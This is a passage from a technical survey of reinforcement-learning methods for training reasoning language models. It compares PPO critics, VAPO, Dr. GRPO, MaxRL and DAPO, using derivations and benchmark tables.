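| VC-PPO, policy $\lambda = 1$ | 29.4 |

With a context of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% on AIME 2024, while GRPO reached 38.9%. The two methods scored within a point of each other on science questions and competitive programming. Most of the training problems were mathematical.

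The last row of the table seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who found that $\lambda = 1$ worked best. One possible explanation is that lowering $\lambda$ in ordinary PPO also worsens the critic's training target, whereas Yuan and colleagues changed only the policy's $\lambda$. Hu and colleagues also averaged each policy update over 8,192 answers, which removes much of the noise that a lower $\lambda$ is meant to reduce. Neither experiment tested these explanations, but later work supports the idea that noise reduction matters less with large batches.

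### VAPO

The same ByteDance team extended the method a few weeks later. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, argued that one fixed $\lambda$ cannot suit both short and long answers. They made it depend on the length $T$ of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

An answer of 1,000 tokens gets $\lambda = 0.98$, and one of 10,000 tokens gets $\lambda = 0.998$. In the longer answer, the reward's weight 100 tokens before the end is 0.82, compared with 0.006 if $\lambda$ were fixed at 0.95.

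At the first token, however, the weight is $(1 - 1/(\alpha T))^T \approx e^{-1/\alpha}$ regardless of length, or about two billionths with $\alpha = 0.05$. VAPO's length-adaptive $\lambda$ thus carries the reward back over roughly the last twentieth of the answer. Before that, the policy learns almost entirely from the critic's predictions. VAPO therefore needs a good critic from the start, and the effect of removing critic pretraining supports this.

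VAPO also uses a higher upper clipping limit and equal weighting of tokens, both taken from DAPO, a critic-free modification of GRPO with several of the same authors. It adds a loss that trains the model to imitate right answers, and it samples 16 answers to each of 512 prompts instead of one answer to each of 8,192. The table shows AIME 2024 scores for Qwen2.5-32B, first for complete methods and then for VAPO with one part removed.

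| Method | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| R1-Zero recipe (GRPO) | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate $\lambda$ values | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45 |
| VAPO without the higher clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without equal token weights | 53 |
| VAPO without imitation of right answers | 54 |
| VAPO without groups | 55 |

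Three repeated runs of VAPO all peaked at 60 or 61, so its ten-point lead over DAPO is unlikely to be luck. But the critic may not account for the whole lead. VAPO also trained the model to imitate right answers, which requires no critic and which DAPO did not do. Without imitation, VAPO scored 54, about four points ahead of DAPO. This comparison comes closest to isolating the critic's effect, though the two methods still differ in other ways.

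VAPO also did better with groups, which is odd because a critic is supposed to make them unnecessary. Gong and colleagues' error formula implies that one answer per prompt would be best when the baseline doesn't depend on the group. Yue and colleagues suggest that having both right and wrong answers to the same prompt gives a clearer contrast.

### What ordinary critics fail to predict

These repairs made critics usable, but Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Bringing Value Models Back* that the critics' predictions were still poor. They froze a policy with eight billion parameters and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success from partial answers. To estimate the true success rates, they had the policy finish each partial answer several times. The large critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and errors varied widely across ten repeats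 of the same setup.

Their explanation is that an ordinary critic must produce its prediction in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Complexity theorists have constructed decision problems whose values probably require more sequential computation than one pass allows. Those problems are artificial, and predicting the value of a partial solution to a mathematics problem may not require as much computation, so the experiment on critic size is better evidence.

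Shan and colleagues replaced the ordinary critic with a language model that reasons in writing before it gives a score from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the policy's size and its recent average reward, because the chance of success depends on which model finishes the answer. Even GPT-5 predicted poorly without enough information about the policy. Across six mathematics benchmarks, policies trained with the reasoning critic kept improving after those trained with ordinary PPO and critic-free methods had levelled off. The drawback is that a second model must write text for every segment of every answer.

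Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a more specific fault, which they named value flattening. At 19 points in each of 64 answers, they had the policy write between 128 and 256 continuations and counted how many were right. The success rates often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions barely moved. These sharp changes count against DeepSeek's argument that critics suit reasoning models badly because the models so often correct themselves. If self-correction made early steps uninformative, the measured success rates should have been fairly flat too.

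Part of the explanation lies in the critic's loss. When every token has the same target $r$, the average squared error over an answer splits into two terms:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(V_t - r)^2 = (\bar V - r)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (V_t - \bar V)^2,$$

where $\bar V$ is the mean prediction. The last term penalises any variation within the answer. Neighbouring tokens also have nearly identical contexts, so thousands of similar updates push their predictions in the same direction.

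Li and colleagues therefore trained the critic at only three points in each answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and added a fourth near the end of long answers. They call this method SP³O. The table gives average accuracy in percent for two Qwen3 base models, on seven mathematics benchmarks and on six tests of general reasoning.

| Method | 4B, mathematics | 4B, general | 8B, mathematics | 8B, general |
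|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 37.60 | 51.95 | 48.50 | 64.38 |
| GRPO | 39.26 | 56.44 | 47.91 | 64.91 |
| SP³O | 45.57 | 59.28 | 50.51 | 66.37 |

In mathematics, the method beats GRPO by 6.3 points on the smaller model and 2.6 on the larger one. It is less certain why the method works. Over many answers, the squared error is lowest when each prediction equals the true success rate, so the penalty on variation can flatten a critic only when its training has been limited. When Li and colleagues chose the three points at random, the smaller model scored 36.59%, slightly worse than with ordinary PPO. Random points are also few and usually far apart, so they should have brought much of the same benefit.

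### Showing the critic the solution

A critic is used only in training, so it can use information that the policy must not have. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) tested this at Mistral AI in *Le Critique* by giving the critic either a reference answer or the other answers in the group with their marks. This does not bias the gradient at $\lambda = 1$, because neither depends on the token that the critic is judging. Giving the critic the final mark of the answer itself would bias the gradient, because that mark depends on the token.

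Sudoku shows why the extra information helps. To judge a half-filled grid, an ordinary critic has to work out whether it can still be completed, which amounts to solving much of the puzzle. A critic that is also given the solved grid only has to check whether the filled-in cells match it.

Venkatraman and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on Sudoku, a mixture of short reasoning puzzles, and problems about the inputs and outputs of programs. Training with the informed critic gave the highest training reward on all three. The ordinary critic did better than the group mean on the puzzle mixture, slightly worse on the program problems and clearly worse on Sudoku.

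They also proposed a safer way to add a critic to an existing GRPO system. Their method, Tether, mixes the leave-one-out baseline $b_i$ with the critic's prediction:

$$b_{i,t} = (1 - w)\, b_i + w\, V_{i,t}.$$

The weight $w$ starts at zero. After each batch, the trainer finds the value of $w$ that would have best predicted that batch's rewards, then moves $w$ toward that value for the next batch. Fitting $w$ on the same batch it is used for would let an answer's reward influence its own baseline. Tether beat the ordinary critic on four tasks. Compared with the group mean, it did better on the puzzles and formal proofs, equally well on the programs, and worse on Sudoku.

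Each critic run needed two extra machines with eight accelerators each, one to train the critic and one to run it. This raised the total from two machines to four for the puzzles and from four to six for Sudoku. Each method generated the same number of answers in the comparisons but did not get the same computing time, and a GRPO run with two more machines could have generated more answers.

A smaller experiment in *Le Critique* helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about $\lambda$. On the puzzles, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly improved training. At that value, the first token of an 8,192-token answer still gets 40% of the final reward. Researchers who compare only 0.95 with 1 would miss the useful range.

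### One answer per prompt

A critic can replace groups altogether only if it is stable without them. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) looked for sources of instability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A sound method should reach nearly 100% on such a small set, but ordinary PPO collapsed.

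They changed one thing at a time. The policy became stable once they limited the absolute change in each token's probability instead of the ratio between its new and old probabilities. The critic was supposed to predict the probability of success, but its predictions often fell outside the range from 0 to 1, so they passed its output through a function that keeps it in that range. They also stopped dividing the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch. Late in training, when the policy gets most problems right, the advantages should become small. Dividing them by a small standard deviation makes the updates large again, even though much of what remains is noise.

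The complete recipe, BPCO, uses one answer per prompt and a length-adaptive $\lambda$ with $\alpha = 0.4$, so about 8% of the final reward reaches the first token. Qi and colleagues compared it with a group baseline that subtracts the mean reward of 16 answers. Both methods used the same total number of answers and the same policy objective. Trained on 40,300 mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with BPCO in both training reward and AIME 2025 score. Of two mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion parameters, one did better with BPCO and the other did about equally well with either method.

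This is cleaner evidence for critics than VAPO's lead over DAPO, because the methods differed only in how they estimated advantages. The comparison still doesn't account for the resources needed to train the critic. Showing the critic reference answers improved results on the large set of problems, but on the small one the AIME score peaked earlier and then declined.

### Batch size and the length of the task

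Most of these comparisons used a single batch size. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI varied it systematically across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. A larger batch averages out noise but cannot remove bias. A critic with $\lambda$ below 1 reduces noise but adds bias, so they argue that it should help most when batches are small.

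They measured how well an estimated gradient points in the true direction, using the cosine of the angle between the two. For a batch of $B$ answers it is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}},$$

where $c$ is the cosine that an unlimited batch would reach and $\nu$ measures the noise. A plain group mean has $c = 1$, since it changes only the length of the expected gradient. Suppose it has $\nu = 1{,}500$, while PPO has $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 500$. These numbers are invented, but they show the pattern. With 128 answers PPO's cosine is 0.41 and GRPO's is 0.28. With 16,384 answers they are 0.89 and 0.96, and the two curves cross at about 3,800.

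Longer tasks should move the crossing point to larger batches. An answer's gradient is a sum of one term per token, and these terms are uncorrelated, so the bound on the gradient's average squared norm grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The reward still lies between 0 and 1. Unless the true gradient also grows, the noise can increase in proportion to the number of tokens.

Experiments on simulated control tasks supported this. In a pendulum-balancing task, GRPO needed 4 attempts per update to overtake a PPO variant that relied heavily on its critic when episodes lasted 5 actions, 256 when they lasted 25, and 65,536 when they lasted 200. In a more complicated running-robot task with episodes of 200 actions, PPO variants that relied less on the critic were still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch size.

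In their language-model experiments, Wei and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics and a four-billion-parameter agent on computer-terminal tasks of up to 64 turns each. PPO used one answer per prompt and GRPO used up to 16. A larger $\alpha$ means less reliance on the critic. The first token of a long answer gets almost none of the final reward when $\alpha$ is 0.1, 14% when it is 0.5 and 51% when it is 1.5. The table gives average test scores in percent.

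| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
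| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the critic's lead shrinks steadily and is gone by 1,024 answers. At that size, relying heavily on the critic hurts performance, which casts doubt on VAPO's even lower $\alpha$ of 0.05 as a general choice. On the terminal tasks, GRPO trails PPO by as much as 5.9 points at 512 answers and catches up at 2,048. Those results come from one training run per setting, so the exact gaps are uncertain, though PPO leads in all four comparisons at the smaller sizes.

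The critics had access to reference solutions or to the hidden tests. In mathematics, giving the critic the solutions changed the policy's accuracy on held-out problems by at most 0.9 points, even though the critic predicted the final reward much better near the end of an answer. That improvement may come too late to help, since the policy has already made most of its decisions by then.

Wei and colleagues also found that, on the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 accelerator-hours instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours of critic pretraining, which several runs shared, but PPO would still use far less computing time if all of it were counted toward one run. At 2,048 answers per update, however, GRPO reaches the same score as PPO with 18 to 29% less computing time.

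PPO might hold its lead longer with a better critic. Wei and colleagues rescaled the advantages across each batch, which Qi and colleagues had found harmful. Wei and colleagues also trained the critic on every token, which Li and colleagues blame for flat predictions. However, all the language models were small, and larger ones may need different batch sizes.

DeepSeek's early runs, which used 512 or 1,024 answers per update on single-turn problems, are consistent with this. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, the best critic improved scores by 0.8 points at 256 answers and not at all at 1,024, so DeepSeek lost little by dropping its critic. A developer who trains agents without a critic on batches of 512 may lose considerably more.

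## Dr. GRPO and what the two normalisations do

Besides subtracting the group mean, GRPO divides each answer's loss by the number of tokens in the answer and each group's advantages by their standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that both divisions are mistakes. They removed both and named the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Apart from clipping, Dr. GRPO is the same as leave-one-out REINFORCE up to a constant factor.

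### Dividing by the length of the answer

In the original objective, every token in answer $i$ has weight $A_i/T_i$. A wrong answer in the running example has an advantage of $-0.58$, so each token gets $-0.00058$ if the answer is 1,000 tokens long, and a tenth of that if it is 10,000 tokens long. Tokens in a right answer get a larger positive weight when the answer is short. Liu and colleagues concluded that dividing by length trains the policy to produce shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

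Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer answer also has more tokens to push down, so the numerator grows along with the denominator. That is true of a single answer's loss, but the average update still changes. If we hold the baseline $b$ fixed and leave out the standard deviation, the steps that led to the policy gradient now give

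$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{r-b}{T}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{r-b}{T}\right].$$

Training therefore behaves as if the reward were $(r-b)/T$. With $b = 0.25$, a right answer gets 0.00075 at 1,000 tokens and 0.000075 at 10,000, while a wrong answer gets $-0.00025$ at 1,000 tokens and $-0.000025$ at 10,000. The baseline also no longer cancels on average, because $b/T$ depends on the length of the answer.

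Fatemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Liu's by a different argument. The update on a wrong answer lowers the probability of the token that ended it, so they expect the model to write longer answers afterwards. But the update also lowers the probability of all the earlier tokens, which kept the answer going. Without the length division, these effects cancel on average unless stopping is correlated with being wrong.

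Division by answer length fits their experiment better than their own explanation does. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that it never solved, so every answer received a reward of $-0.5$. This constant reward contained no information about correctness, yet the answers grew longer as the loss fell. The loss was averaged over the tokens of each answer, which penalised long wrong answers less than short ones. PPO's critic may also have contributed to the growth in length.

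Wrong answers tend to be long anyway, partly because hard problems lead to both failures and long attempts. Fatemi and colleagues found that one small reasoning model's right answers on the MATH500 benchmark averaged 3,518 tokens, while its wrong answers averaged 11,519. Dividing by length therefore gives each token in a typical wrong answer less than a third of the weight it would have in an answer as long as a typical right one.

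PPO's published formula does not divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, including TRL and the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero. They suspect it came from pretraining, where programmers pack text into sequences of equal length, so dividing by length is the same as dividing by a constant. They instead divide by a fixed constant, such as the maximum answer length.

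"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO by using each to train a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on questions from MATH. Answers grew longer as the reward rose with both methods, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model was about as accurate as the GRPO model, and its wrong answers were much shorter. A three-billion-parameter Llama model with extra pretraining on mathematics showed the same pattern in answer length.

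This experiment removed both divisions at once. The length division is the more likely cause of the difference in length, since it acts on length directly, but dividing by the standard deviation could also contribute by changing how much hard prompts count. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with Dr. GRPO in 27 hours on eight accelerators. It solved 43.3% of AIME 2024, a record for its size at the time, but they did not train the same model with GRPO for comparison.

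This result means that some of the growth in R1-Zero's answer length, which many readers took as a sign of deeper reasoning, may have come from the smaller per-token penalty on long wrong answers. It is unclear how much, because DeepSeek's published formula for R1 treats each answer as a whole and doesn't show whether the code divided by length. Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base produced phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning, and that R1-Zero's answers with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

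Some evidence suggests that dividing by response length lowers accuracy as well as using more tokens. VAPO gives all tokens equal weight, as DAPO does, and its AIME score fell by seven points without this change. That run used a critic and produced much longer answers than Liu and colleagues' small models did, so the loss of accuracy may grow with answer length.

### The standard deviation as the size of the update

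Suppose that $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, with at least one right and one wrong. Leave length aside and write $s_i$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, with $\bar s_+$ for its average over the right answers and $\bar s_-$ for its average over the wrong ones. The group mean is $k/G$, and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k}{G}\left(1 - \frac{k}{G}\right)} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

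A right answer has advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and a wrong one $-k/(G\sigma)$. Adding up the $k$ right answers and the $G-k$ wrong ones gives

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i s_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{k}{G}\left(1 - \frac{k}{G}\right)\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big).$$

The two factors containing $k$ multiply to $\sigma^2$, so after GRPO divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, the update is $\sigma$ times the difference between the two averages. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It holds for any model and any group size if the trainer makes one update per batch. The division changes the factor from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma$, so the update is still proportional to the standard deviation.

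In the running example, $\sigma \approx 0.433$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1875$. Dividing by $\sigma$ makes the update about 2.3 times as large. This factor is larger for groups whose answers are mostly right or mostly wrong than for evenly split groups, so adjusting the learning rate can't cancel it.

| Right answers out of 8 | Factor with the division | Factor without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 | 3.0 |
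| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 2.3 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 0.234 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 2.0 |

In both columns, the factor is largest when half of the group's answers are right. A group with a single right answer gets 66% of the maximum with division by the standard deviation and 44% without it.

### Three objectives

When groups are large, $k/G$ is close to the success rate $p$, and the factors reveal what the training is maximising. The average of $s$ over right answers is then $\nabla p / p$. Over wrong answers it is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, since the average over all answers is zero. The difference between them is

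$$\bar s_+ - \bar s_- = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

Multiplying by $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$ leaves $\nabla p$, so Dr. GRPO performs gradient ascent on the success rate. Multiplying by $\sigma$ leaves $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng) both derived this objective for GRPO in October 2025.

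*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a third option, MaxRL, which divides by the group mean. In the running example, this gives right answers an advantage of $0.75/0.25 = 3$ and wrong ones $-1$. For large groups the update becomes $\nabla p/p$, the gradient of $\log p$.

The derivative of each objective shows how much a small gain in the success rate is worth on prompts of different difficulty.

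| Divide the advantage by | Objective | Weight at $p = 0.05$ | At $p = 0.5$ | At $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Mean | $\log p$ | 20 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Without division, one more right answer in a hundred counts equally on every prompt. The arcsine objective gives that answer 2.3 times as much weight on a prompt the model almost never or almost always solves as on one it solves half the time. The logarithm favours only the hard prompts, so raising the success rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%.

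Small groups only approximate these objectives. The logarithm has the series

$$\log p = -\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^j}{j},$$

where $(1-p)^j$ is the probability that $j$ answers all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the first term, since maximising $-(1-p)$ is the same as maximising $p$. MaxRL in its practical form, with $G$ answers per prompt, keeps the first $G-1$ terms. With 16 answers, its weight at $p = 0.05$ is 10.7 instead of 20. More answers therefore change the objective itself, whereas with leave-one-out REINFORCE they only reduce noise.

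GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts also shrinks when groups are small. Bay and Yearick's figures imply that with groups of eight, the ratio of the weight at $p = 0.05$ to the weight at $p = 0.5$ falls from 2.3 to about 1.3.

### How much of the gradient moves

The effect on a whole training run depends on how many prompts lie near the extremes. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They counted a problem as extreme if the model solved it less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. Under the large-group formulas, the division raises the extreme problems' share of the total gradient from 13.9% to 24.7% and lowers the share from problems solved 40 to 60% of the time from 22.8% to 17.5%.

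These figures come from a calculation, not from training a language model. The calculation assumes very large groups and that $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ has the same length for every prompt, which may not hold in a real model. When Bay and Yearick simulated training with groups of eight and one parameter per prompt, extreme problems' share of the gradient was 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it, so at that group size the division may shift less than three percent of the gradient.

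In the same simulation, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 99%, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. Part of that lead may come from larger updates. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update unless the trainer lowers the learning rate.

### Whether "bias" is the right word

Liu and colleagues call the reweighting a "difficulty bias". GRPO's update is a biased estimate of the gradient of $p$, and larger groups do not remove the bias. But Davis and Recht show that, for every group size, GRPO with one update per batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of some function of $p$. For large groups, this function is close to the arcsine objective. The dispute is therefore about which objective to choose.

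Yang and colleagues use the word differently, to mean the distortion that appears when one looks only at mixed groups. They prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove it.

All three objectives increase with $p$, so a model that could solve every prompt would maximise all of them. On a single prompt, the choice of objective affects only the speed of learning. With many prompts, improving on one can make the model worse on another, and the weights determine which gains come first. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$. They compare the debate to the one over log loss and hinge loss, two ways of training a classifier that give similar results with enough data.

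MaxRL disagrees and treats the logarithm as the principled choice, because supervised learning maximises the log-probability of the correct label. Davis and Recht reply in effect that this reading works only if there is one correct answer. The analogy seems reasonable for a competition problem with a whole-number solution, where the final number can be the label and the reasoning a hidden step, but it is weaker for a programming task, where many different programs pass the tests.

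The length division is harder to defend as a choice of objective, and "bias" seems the right word for it. It gives equally correct answers to the same prompt different weights if their lengths differ, and it penalises long wrong answers less than short ones. No function of $p$ can describe this, and a developer who wanted shorter answers would hardly choose a rule that lengthens the wrong ones.

### Arguments over the standard deviation

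The main argument against the division is that developers usually report average accuracy, which is the average of $p$, and the division makes training optimise a different objective. The extra weight on prompts that the model already solves 95% of the time is especially hard to justify, since accuracy on those prompts has little room to improve.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), on the collapse of reasoning in agents, proves a lower bound on the error of a prompt's gradient estimate, and the division makes this bound grow as one over the variance of the rewards. That variance is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about five times smaller, 0.0475, at $p = 0.05$. However, the division multiplies a prompt's true gradient by the same number as its noise, so no single prompt becomes less reliable. Any harm comes from combining prompts in a batch. If $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ has the same average squared length $S$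 everywhere, the noise per answer is about $p(1-p)S$ without the division and $S$ with it. With the division, very hard prompts therefore add as much noise to the batch as moderate ones, but usually less useful gradient.

One reply is that hard prompts deserve extra weight. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that users often sample $K$ answers and keep one that works. Those users care about Pass@K, the probability that at least one answer is correct, which equals $1-(1-p)^K$ for a success rate of $p$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $K(1-p)^{K-1}$. For $K = 8$, this is 5.6 at $p = 0.05$ and 0.06 at $p = 0.5$. For these users, training on the plain success rate puts far too much weight on prompts that the model already solves often.

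But the standard deviation is a clumsy way to favour hard prompts, because it favours easy ones equally. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyse a correction that multiplies GRPO's advantages by one minus the group mean. The weight becomes $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 4.4 at $p = 0.05$ and 0.23 at $p = 0.95$. The corresponding objective is

$$\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

They interpret the second term, which is largest at $p = 0.5$, as regularisation that discourages overfitting to the training prompts. Moonshot had already achieved much the same effect in Kimi k1.5 by sampling each problem in proportion to its failure rate.

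Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way of setting the step size. In gradient ascent, the safe step size depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. If the slope changes quickly, a long step can overshoot. For a simplified model, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. Within a small region around the current parameters, the bound is a constant times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the quantity by which GRPO divides. Prompts with success rates near 0 or 1 therefore have low curvature, and the division lets the policy take longer steps on them.

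Their proof assumes exact gradients, one right answer per prompt, and a policy much simpler than a neural network. It also assumes that gradients from different prompts are at right angles, so that learning from one prompt never affects performance on another. Under these conditions, GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than plain REINFORCE if the reward's standard deviation, averaged over prompts and steps, is below 0.4. A prompt has a standard deviation of 0.4 when its success rate is 20% or 80%. Both guarantees are worst-case limits, so the better one doesn't prove that GRPO learns faster.

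Measurements on real models partly support the assumptions. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, an approximate measure of curvature had a correlation of 0.41 with the variance of the rewards. Gradients from different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start but less so as training went on, so the argument is strongest early in a run.

### Training with and without the division

Ge and colleagues trained models with the same group-mean baseline but divided the advantages by each group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's standard deviation, or not at all. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, the three methods' accuracies on the training prompts overlapped for about 100 steps. By step 300, accuracy was about 3 points higher on easy prompts and 7 points higher on hard ones with division by the group's standard deviation than with no division, though the gap later narrowed. Dividing by the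 batch's standard deviation also did worse than dividing by the group's, which suggests that the gain came from how prompts were weighted and not from larger steps.

With a seven-billion-parameter model, the results depended on the training data. When trained on harder MATH problems and tested on a separate competition set, the three methods ranked in the same order as before, but Ge and colleagues ran each method only once. When they trained on a wider set that the model had already largely solved, they ran each method three times, and the final accuracies were within one standard deviation of one another. They expected this because the few prompts left to learn from were about equally difficult.

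A fourth method, IS-GRPO, had a small lead on that largely solved set. It chooses prompts with probability proportional to the standard deviation of their rewards, then divides by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel, so in the idealised version the average update points along the gradient of the plain success rate. The most successful method in a paper that defends dividing by the standard deviation therefore has the same objective as Dr. GRPO. It gains by sampling fewer answers to prompts that the model already solves reliably.

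Other direct tests show small differences in accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports 80-step runs with a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds, against 52.6% for standard GRPO with one. The 1.5-point gap between the two Dr. GRPO runs is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between the better one and GRPO. Replacing only the length division with a constant, or dividing by the mean, also made no clear difference. Such short runs leave little time for the choice of weights to affect accuracy.

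*GDPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards at once, tested the division on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the correct format. Averaged over five runs, removing the division lowered accuracy only from 30.18% to 29.26%, but it lowered correct formatting from 76.33% to 0%. The total reward here has more than two possible values, so the identity for right-or-wrong marks does not apply. Still, a developer who removes the division from a system with mixed rewards may need to rebalance them.

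The largest gains in these papers come from dividing by the mean, as MaxRL does. In one test in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, a very small model learned to solve mazes from a supply of one million, so it rarely saw the same maze twice. MaxRL with 4 answers per maze did better than leave-one-out REINFORCE with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. When a 360-million-parameter model trained on GSM8K for 50 passes through the data, GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE improved faster at first but peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them at around 30 and kept improving.

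The same paper compares MaxRL with GRPO on Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics prompts per step. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on the first attempt, and its advantage was clearer with many attempts. Given a large number of attempts, GRPO often solved fewer problems than the untrained model, whereas MaxRL solved more in seven of eight cases. With a perfect checker to pick out right answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage.

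These results support giving extra weight to hard prompts, at least when training is long and the prompts start out difficult. They give less support to dividing by the standard deviation, which also gives extra weight to easy prompts. The paper suggests that this could be why GRPO loses variety when the data contain many easy prompts, but does not test this explanation.

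## DAPO, entropy collapse and groups that teach nothing

In early 2025, Yu, Zhang and colleagues from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe on the base model Qwen2.5-32B (*DAPO*, 2025). Their plain GRPO run scored 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47%. They suspected that DeepSeek had left out important details. They added five changes one after another and reached 50%.

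| Method | AIME 2024 (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | |
| + leave cut-off answers out of the loss | 36 | +6 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| + penalise very long answers gradually | 41 | +3 |
| + average over tokens | 42 | +1 |
| + replace silent groups | 50 | +8 |

The gains in the last column are rough, because one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points and each gain depends on the changes already in place. In VAPO's ablation, for example, the higher clipping limit accounted for 14 points.

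In each round, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, and the trainer made 16 updates from them. DAPO dropped the KL penalty but kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The team also rewrote its training problems so that every answer was an integer, which is hard for a checker to misread. For example, if the original answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$, they asked for the answer in the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$ to be reported as $k + m + n$, which is 19.

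### Answers cut off at the length limit

Training requires a maximum answer length. An answer that hits the limit usually has no final result, so the checker marks it wrong, even if the reasoning was sound and nearly finished. Yu and colleagues first removed these answers from the loss, which made training much steadier and raised the score by six points.

But if cut-off answers have no effect on the update, the policy has little reason to stay within the limit. The team therefore added a penalty that grows over the last 4,096 of the 20,480 tokens allowed:

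$$
r_{\text{length}} =
\begin{cases}
0 & T \le 16{,}384 \\
(16{,}384 - T)/4{,}096 & 16{,}384 < T \le 20{,}480 \\
-1 & T > 20{,}480.
\end{cases}
$$

The reward for correctness was $+1$ or $-1$. A right answer of 18,432 tokens therefore received $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

### Averaging over tokens

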